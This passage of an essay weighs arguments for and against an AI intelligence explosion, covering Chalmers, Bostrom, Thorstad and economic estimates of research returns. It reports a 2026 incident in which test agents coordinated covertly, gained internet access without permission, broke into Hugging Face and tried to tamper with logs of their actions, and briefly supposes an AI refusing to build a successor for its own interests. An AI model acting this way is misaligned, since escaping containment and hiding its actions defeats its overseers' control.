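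The Standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter seems closer to a fair comparison between machines and people, because it lets a model keep its train of thought between moves, as a human player does. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, but with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

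The 99.9% run was efficient in actions but not in money. It cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Some of the progress may also come from practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes evidence that this had happened with the earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the right number for each colour in ARC puzzles, although it hadn't been given the code. ARC Prize therefore made the new test's private games unlike the public ones.

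Even with those reservations, Chollet's 2017 description of AI is out of date. His examples were systems that could only play Go or classify images. By March 2026 his foundation had a narrower objection, which was that AI reasoning works where a model knows enough about a field and its answers can be checked exactly, but that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still far off. This is more useful than the original claim because it identifies the parts of AI research that should be hardest to automate.

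ARC Prize doesn't consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world doesn't. But it has announced, in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, that it is exploring how to test for recursive self-improvement. Chollet's arguments about civilisation and bottlenecks don't depend on puzzle scores, so he could accept every result in the table and still expect no intelligence explosion.

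### A society of machines

Chollet used the social nature of intelligence to argue that an explosion was impossible. Nine years later, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all from a Google research team, start from almost the same premise in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* but expect an explosion. They think the picture of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

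They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of living and working together, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on existing knowledge without each having to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy.

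Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI models. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate arguments between different points of view as they work through a problem. Training that rewarded only correct answers made this more common, and deliberately encouraging it improved accuracy. On a larger scale, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) can copy itself, give the copies different parts of a problem and combine their results. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of such agents, and they compare the growth of intelligence to the growth of a city.

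This is a good correction to the idea of a lone genius in a box, but it doesn't settle how fast an explosion could be. Yudkowsky had already written that it makes little practical difference whether a system is one agent or a hundred if it pursues its goals coherently. The historical comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because writing and law took many generations to spread as people learned them, whereas software agents can copy one another and exchange results at once. And if one model can contain a society of debating voices, the distinction between a single mind and a society becomes less clear.

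Evans and colleagues also write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", in these internal debates and in people's work with AI. That stretches the term, because new forms of cooperation could change every profession without compressing years of AI progress into months.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on the word. The main method of making AI behave well today is to train a model on human judgments of its answers. This resembles a parent correcting a child, and they doubt it can work for billions of agents. They want roles, rules and checks like those of courts and markets, with some AI systems auditing others and people taking part throughout. An incident in 2026 shows why this could be urgent. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents computer-security tests to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues describe how agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained internet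 access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

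## What is the strongest argument that an explosion would follow?

Good argued in a few sentences that a machine that designs machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. In 2010 Chalmers devoted much of a long paper to filling in the steps. He set out the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He didn't claim the argument was conclusive, and he named the step he thought opponents should attack.

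### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.

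If all three are true, superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation, the idea that we could build a working copy of the brain because the brain is a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any algorithm could do what the brain does, because he thinks the brain uses special quantum processes. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build something that uses the same processes, since his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. He takes more seriously the objection that something non-physical affects how the brain works and can't be built. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't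 consider the matter closed.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because improving how people conceive doesn't produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation has the same problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still only as clever as the original. So the method that best supports his first premise gives no direct support to his second. Chalmers fills the gap by suggesting that emulated researchers, running fast or in large groups, would find another method. Machine learning doesn't have this gap, because a better learning algorithm or more training can produce a better system. Companies already build today's leading models this way, so his second premise looks stronger now than it did when emulation was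 the main example.

For the third premise, suppose people build the first AI+, and call its lead over them in intelligence δ. If that machine can build another that is better by at least δ, and each new machine can do the same, then enough steps will reach any level of intelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because every step has to be at least δ. That is true, but we still need a reason to think that a machine will always be able to take a step that large.

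### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's reason is the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the best system it can design is 10% more intelligent than the best its maker could design.

Chalmers admits that the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that series with two others, each starting from human intelligence, which is set at 1.

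| Generation | Gains stay at 10% | Gains halve (10%, 5%, 2.5%) | Gains shrink more slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

When the gain halves with each generation, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than a human, even if each generation takes only a second. In the last column, where the gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation, intelligence has no ceiling, but it takes more than 600 generations to double and about 60 billion billion to grow a hundredfold. An opponent therefore needs to show only that the gains shrink quickly enough, not that they stop.

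Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold forever either. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations, which he suggests might be enough for superintelligence. At one year per generation, that would take about half a century, which fits his "within decades" but is too slow for an explosion.

To argue that the explosion would be fast, Chalmers adds that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain. He also describes a separate "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose processor speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would eventually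 stop this. A speed explosion could happen without any gain in intelligence, and gains in intelligence could accumulate slowly.

Whether the proportionality thesis is true also depends on how we measure intelligence. Suppose four successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some test, so that each doubles the score of the last. On a logarithmic version of that scale, the same machines score 2, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, and the gains shrink from 15% to 13% to under 12%, so the thesis is true only on the original scale. Chalmers replies that we should use only scales that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, but this doesn't help much, since few people have intuitions about what it means to be 10% more intelligent.

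Chalmers's better answer is a version of the argument that doesn't rely on intelligence. It requires some ability, perhaps programming, that lets systems with more of it build systems with even more. It also requires that other abilities we care about, such as doing science, increase along with it. If both hold, those other abilities will explode too. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for science than for happiness, although good designers might be able to create happy systems without being happy themselves.

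### Defeaters, and a parody

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters are cases where someone could build the next system but doesn't want to, or where others stop them.

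A critical account of one of Chalmers's talks, published by the think tank IEET, took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. That would make the argument empty, since superintelligence will obviously arrive if nothing prevents it. But Chalmers's 2010 paper explicitly rejects this reading. If the proportionality thesis is false, machines lack the ability to keep making large improvements, and this counts as a failure of his argument, not as a defeater.

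Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle. Governments might ban the research, and an AI+ might refuse to build a successor because it saw that a successor was against its interests. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States would prevent AI+, they agreed that it wouldn't, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Amodei's proposed waiting period between models would be a mild motivational defeater, because it would delay the loop without showing that it doesn't work.

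Chalmers's 2010 paper drew 26 responses, seven of them from people he counted as wholehearted sceptics. He complained in his reply that only three of the seven had addressed his arguments in detail, and that none of the 26 had focused on the proportionality thesis. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that a gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years.

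The most revealing objection was a parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. So an argument with the same form as Good's can fail because proportionality fails. An AI company can change the system being trained as well as the training, which removes the limit of a fixed brain, but that doesn't establish proportionality for machines.

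Chalmers also argued that even if the best possible algorithms are only a little better than the brain's, machines could be much faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years with hundreds of geniuses. He wrote that if it wasn't as far above us as we are above mice, it would at least be as far above us as we are above dogs.

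### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaced Chalmers's chain of machines with a rate:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is close to a definition, so it can't be used to predict anything without assumptions about how the two quantities change.

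Bostrom assumed that once a system does most of the work of improving itself, its optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. Suppose its intelligence doubles in the first year. If recalcitrance stays constant, every later doubling also takes a year, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the next doublings take two years, then four. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, they take six months, then three, and intelligence reaches infinity two years from the start.

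Bostrom's model of an explosion gets its dramatic results from assuming falling recalcitrance, meaning that a system becomes easier to improve as it gets smarter. Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in the model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures also assume that human designers keep supplying enough effort to double the system's intelligence every 18 months by themselves, and that the AI initially matches their effort.

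### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Ten years after Chalmers's reply, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gave the proportionality thesis the attention Chalmers had hoped for. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

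Thorstad first argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth is common but usually ends. For example, a famous 1960 model, fitted to earlier growth, predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and is now a little over 8 billion.

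In the comments on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, one reader replied that the world economy has followed an accelerating curve over the very long run, so it wouldn't be extraordinary if the pattern continued. But that pattern depended partly on population growth. For most of history, more people produced more inventions, which supported more people, until richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore this loop, because a company can spend its income on more automated researchers. How extraordinary an explosion seems therefore depends on whether we compare it with growth since 1975 or with growth over thousands of years. Starting with a low probability is reasonable, but most of the grounds for doing so are in Thorstad's other four reasons, which we shouldn't count twice.

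One of these is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Keeping up Moore's law took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it.

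Thorstad is probably right that the problems get harder, but harder problems don't always mean slower progress, as the commenter on *Summary* points out. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for four decades because companies kept adding researchers. Thorstad's examples show how fast the problems get harder, but they don't show how fast a workforce of AI systems would grow.

Another reason is bottlenecks. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a program's work can run faster but the remaining tenth can't, the program can never become more than ten times as fast. Mines, chip factories and power plants could limit self-improving AI in the same way. The arithmetic is correct, but a bottleneck need not prevent an explosion, because a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would still count as one for Chan and colleagues.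 A tenfold limit would, however, rule out the thousandfold accelerations that Bostrom had in mind.

Physical limits are the least controversial of the five. The smallest transistors are about ten atoms across, they produce more heat than engineers can easily remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a ceiling. But, as with Kelly's argument about limits, the ceiling could be far above the human brain, and knowing the width of a transistor doesn't help us estimate how far.

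Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and few people believe they did.

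This argument depends heavily on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. A lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A straight line in Elo is therefore an exponential curve in the odds of winning. Neither Elo nor the odds of winning is the true measure of chess ability, so the straight line doesn't by itself show that returns are poor. Chalmers's problem of measurement therefore also weakens his critic's argument.

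### Turing and Moore's law

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more damaging than his general reasons for doubt. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought a fairly small difference in ability was why Turing produced a computer and the average person produced "nothing of importance".

Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when discoveries were easier to make. A sceptic can agree that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall. The example also relies on equating intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design a computer. Chalmers's more general version allows him to replace intelligence with design ability, but the example still fails because Turing's machines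 couldn't design anything. Both objections succeed and leave the proportionality thesis without support, though they don't show that it is false.

Bostrom gave more reasons than Chalmers did, including five for expecting low recalcitrance, all of which Thorstad examines. Three are ordinary ways to improve a system. Programmers could refine the first brain emulation, train a machine on something like the whole Library of Congress, or give it better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think that the gains would continue for long. He notes that people already have the Library of Congress and that its benefits have been limited. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight could produce superintelligence and that a machine's general reasoning could become good enough for it to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad fairly objects that these restate the hope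 of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom also used Moore's law to justify his assumption that recalcitrance falls. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays roughly constant, each extra unit must be getting easier to add. Thorstad answers that effort grew, since doubling chip capacity came to take eighteen times as much research as it once had. He concludes that recalcitrance had been rising.

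He is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow for chips, because Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit, not to double the total. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so a doubling at the end added roughly three million times as many transistors as one at the start. The later doubling took eighteen times as much research, so the research needed for each added transistor had fallen by a factor of more than 150,000, almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed.

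To show that recalcitrance rose, Thorstad has to rely on his other claim, that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, then one more unit of intelligence did take eighteen times as much effort in 2014, and Bostrom's model produces no explosion. So Thorstad and Bostrom agree more than it seems about the history of chips, but disagree about which scale to use for intelligence.

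### Copies of a researcher

The most useful scale for an intelligence explosion is how much research a system can do. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, replies to Thorstad and other critics. It assumes that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software.

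When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper online, a reader objected that language models need exponentially more compute for each equal gain in accuracy, and that two copies of one system are not like two different people. Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies could work on different problems rather than all trying to get one answer right. He imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a top lab. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain. A lab that hired people would soon run out of candidates as good as Ava. The reader accepted that a few Avas would be useful but thought that a company full of them would be a "groupthink factory".

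Kirk-Giannini has the better answer to Thorstad's evidence from chess. A better move in one game takes much more computing, but twice as many computers can play twice as many games. Research isn't a set of separate games, though, and a thousand copies of a model will at some point get in each other's way or repeat the same mistake. We could find that point by giving the same research project to ten copies, then to a hundred.

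### Weak and strong versions

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with safety. Similarly, according to the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

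Thorstad dislikes this move. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, he said people were using the word "weak" to "backpedal". He said growth without acceleration, reaching only human-level AI, was "an entirely different claim" that needed its own discussion. He acknowledged that others had built mathematical models that contradict his view, but said he had more often encountered redefinitions.

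He has reason to complain when someone defends the weak version and then draws conclusions from the strong one. But the weak version isn't new. In 2010 Chalmers used "singularity" for Good's process whether or not anything went to infinity, and he wrote that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. There are also many possible outcomes between growth that never accelerates and machines that are orders of magnitude smarter than we are, such as ten years of AI progress in one year. Thorstad's case against the strong version doesn't rule that out.

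Thorstad's wording has become more cautious. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the later version. The newer word fits his arguments better, although he still writes there that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

### What data can test

Some of Thorstad's points are about logic, so no measurement will change them. One example from the 1940s can't establish a general law, intelligence isn't the same as design ability, and a process with a slow step can't go faster than that step. We also can't use an experiment to decide how sceptical to be before we look at the evidence.

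His other points are predictions about AI research, made when there was little evidence from AI itself. He suggested that after decades of work on search and neural networks, the best algorithms might already be near the limit. The 3-SAT algorithm and the steep fall in the training needed to match GPT-2 make that hard to believe. He also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure on which AI's performance, and not only its hardware, had grown exponentially. The length of the research tasks that AI can complete is a good candidate, but it doesn't settle the matter because spending on AI has also grown very quickly.

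The most important of these predictions is that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. So far Thorstad has tested it on drugs, crops and chips. To test it on AI, researchers would have to measure r, the returns to research effort. Even a good measurement would cover only the range of research that people have already done. Thorstad raised this objection to Chalmers's example of Turing, and it applies equally to anyone who extrapolates today's rate of diminishing returns to machines far more intelligent than humans.

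## Would diminishing returns stop the loop?

Thorstad's figure for chips, that Moore's law came to need eighteen times as much research, comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms, and everywhere they looked, effort was rising steeply while each researcher achieved less.

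That is good evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that a self-improving loop would stall. Research effort rose eighteenfold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of transistors therefore needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If chips did the research themselves, and twice as many transistors could do the work of twice as many people, each doubling would supply 100% more researchers for a problem that had become 15% harder. So in the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, r, the returns to research effort, is about 5, far above the level at which progress would speed up.

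The American economy as a whole looks very different. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reworked the data that Bloom and colleagues had used. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 0.27. If the number of researchers had grown only as fast as productivity, progress would have faded.

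Erdil and colleagues also found that these data are only weak evidence that research effort matters. Both lines rise so steadily that 66 years of figures contain about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems. The team couldn't rule out, at the usual statistical threshold, that the number of researchers had no effect. Hardly anyone believes that, but two steadily rising lines reveal little about cause and effect, and most of the evidence on AI has the same form.

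### A model with two exponents

Economists usually describe the race between effort and difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI like this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. Algorithmic efficiency is one measure of A.

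The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team can keep improving the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles in quality. Bloom and colleagues found, in effect, that β is above 0.

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because some repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

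With a fixed human workforce, any β above 0 means that growth slows down. Full automation changes this by making the workforce depend on the software. With a fixed supply of chips, software that is twice as good supports twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β+λ), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). Each time the software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, and slows if r is below 1.

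A critic who says the loop will fade has to show that β is larger than λ. Evidence that AI ideas are getting harder to find shows only that β is positive. The exponents could also change. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating as conditions change, which they call a growth spurt.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

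They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. For progress to become ten times as fast, that efficiency has to double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, they get a total of about 17 months.

The table compares their example with one in which ideas get harder to find twice as fast. The higher β is made up, and everything else stays the same.

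| Doubling of software quality | β = 1.01, r = 1.39 | β = 2.00, r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 6.8 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 10.3 months |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 15.7 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All five | 14 months | 61 months |

In the left-hand case, the later doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into 19 months, which makes this a finite-time singularity. Progress reaches ten times its starting speed by month 17, a hundred times shortly before month 19, and becomes infinitely fast soon afterwards. Chan and colleagues accept that the equation breaks down at that extreme, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited. The calculation is therefore more believable for the first tenfold speed-up than for anything after it.

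Even the first tenfold speed-up depends on λ and β staying constant while the software improves more than 350-fold, and no one has data on AI research that far ahead. That improvement is almost as many doublings as AI went through between 2019 and 2026, when the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold.

The GPT-2 figure also works out to a doubling about every nine months, half the pace in the example, which starts at 4.5 months. Every later step would also take twice as long, so the tenfold speed-up would take nearly three years.

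However, the example starts from today's pace, even though a lab that automated all its research would suddenly have a much larger workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, suggests that this might immediately cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the tenfold speed-up would take less than four months.

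This initial jump matters even if r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, yet the software becomes about 30 times better in less than a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with how fast the best AI systems improve today with the help of new chips and rising budgets. By then, though, the systems would be good enough to do all AI research. Diminishing returns could eventually stop the loop and still leave governments very little time to react.

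### Where the estimates come from

Chan and colleagues took their exponents from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research output by the average rate at which each field's algorithms had become more efficient, and research input by the volume of academic publications in the field, as a stand-in for the number of researchers.

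The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval, the range that has a 90% chance of containing r if the method is sound, is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. So the data for computer vision and reinforcement learning are compatible with a loop that fades.

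Ho and Whitfill took their method from the earlier paper by Erdil and colleagues, who had applied it to two of the same fields and to two older kinds of software: SAT solvers, which solve logic problems such as 3-SAT, and linear programming solvers, which find the best way to allocate resources under fixed constraints. Erdil and colleagues also studied computer chess, where they had enough data to use a more demanding method.

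| Field | Growth of output ÷ growth of input | Fuller estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |

A field can have a high r and still progress slowly. SAT solvers took two years to double in efficiency, while computer vision took nine months. But the simple ratios imply that the number of people publishing on SAT grew by about 8% a year, while the number working on deep learning for vision nearly doubled every year. SAT therefore gained more efficiency for each extra researcher.

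For every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one observation, the average rate of progress over the whole period. They started with a deliberately vague assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90% chance that it lay between about 0.03 and 37.5, then adjusted it to fit that observation. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, the result is almost the same as dividing one growth rate by the other.

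The chess figures show that that division can greatly overestimate r. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers try out changes on a shared testing platform. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, along with the number of tests that the platform ran each day. The simple ratio gave an r of 2.4, but the estimate fell to 0.83 when they fitted the whole series, including a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network. Chess was the one kind of software where they could check the simple method, and its result was almost three times the fitted estimate, which put r well above 1 instead of below it.

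The other estimates aren't necessarily three times too high as well. For linear programming, the two methods differ by less than half. Chess is also an odd comparison because the measured input was the number of tests, not the number of people, so 0.83 is better evidence about the returns to experiments than about the returns to researchers. But chess is the best-documented case in the table and the only one with a central estimate below 1.

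Eth and Davidson started from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of r for computer vision, 1.4. They argued that it left out methods such as better prompting and fine-tuning, which multiply the gains from better training and might as much as double r. New abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. Their best guess was therefore about 1 to 4 under conditions like today's, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the supply of chips stops growing. The direction of each adjustment is reasonable, but the sizes are guesses. If r were 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and if it were 2, each would take about 30% less time.

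### Is r too high because compute was growing?

That last adjustment is the most important, because no field of AI has a record of software progress with a fixed supply of chips. Labs were buying more compute throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Some inventions also bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a fairly small advantage over older designs unless it is trained with a lot of compute.

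Forethought also raises the possibility that each new generation of hardware made new easy discoveries possible, because nobody had yet looked for algorithms that worked at that scale. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of easy discoveries.

Ho and Whitfill tried to include compute, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. According to their figures, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. They estimated that compute took about two-thirds of the research budget, so they gave it that weight in the combined input. On these numbers, software quality grew slightly more slowly than the input, which makes r about 0.96.

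That r is still for a company whose compute is growing. If chips are fixed, only the labour part of the input can grow, and labour has one-third of the weight. Ho and Whitfill conclude that they should then divide all their estimates by three. The central values of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and the loop fades. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the one before, instead of 24% less time.

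This is the strongest reason in the data to expect the loop to fade, but dividing by three depends on an assumption about how far extra labour can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reached opposite answers with two versions of one model. Automated researchers might also learn to get more from small experiments, which would make the historical weights a poor guide.

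### Counting researchers

Even setting aside the problem of compute, a count of publications is a rough measure of research labour. Residual connections, which help very deep networks learn, came to language models from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed them. A count of all AI papers would include those people, along with many whose work had nothing to do with language models. OpenAI's staff numbers leave out the university researchers whose ideas the company uses.

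These errors affect r only if the number of missing researchers grew at a different rate from the number counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute grew more slowly than the companies' did. If so, including them would lower the growth of the input and raise the r of 0.96 they found for OpenAI. A narrow count in a young field could also make r too low, because it starts from almost nobody and can grow much faster than the wider community whose ideas the field uses.

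Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Deep learning attracted researchers partly because it was already working. Erdil and colleagues warn that this could make research effort look more or less productive than it is, depending on what draws people into a field. Economists normally look for something unrelated to progress that changed the number of researchers, but Erdil and colleagues couldn't find a suitable example for chess.

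### Can two researchers do the work of more than two?

The λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' example is strangely high. It implies that a lab that doubled its research staff would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that borrows a value of r from Erdil and colleagues, sets λ at only 0.4.

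Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They blame a lack of data, and hope that the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β, is still roughly right even if each one is wrong. That is plausible, because if software and the number of researchers both grow steadily, the data are enough to estimate the ratio, but not λ or β alone with any precision. In Erdil and colleagues' results for computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02.

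But the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.4 instead of 1.40, β is about 0.29 and the difference falls from 0.39 to 0.11. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last, instead of 76%. Progress still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about four and a half years instead of 17 months. So even someone who accepts the estimates of r has little reason to trust the 17-month estimate.

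### Better researchers or more of them?

The estimates of r for AI also measure a different kind of efficiency from the one that drives the loop. In the model, the workforce grows when AI researchers take less compute to run. The estimates use training efficiency, which is the compute needed to create a system of a given ability. A lab that halves this can train a more capable system, but the saving doesn't let it run twice as many copies of the old one.

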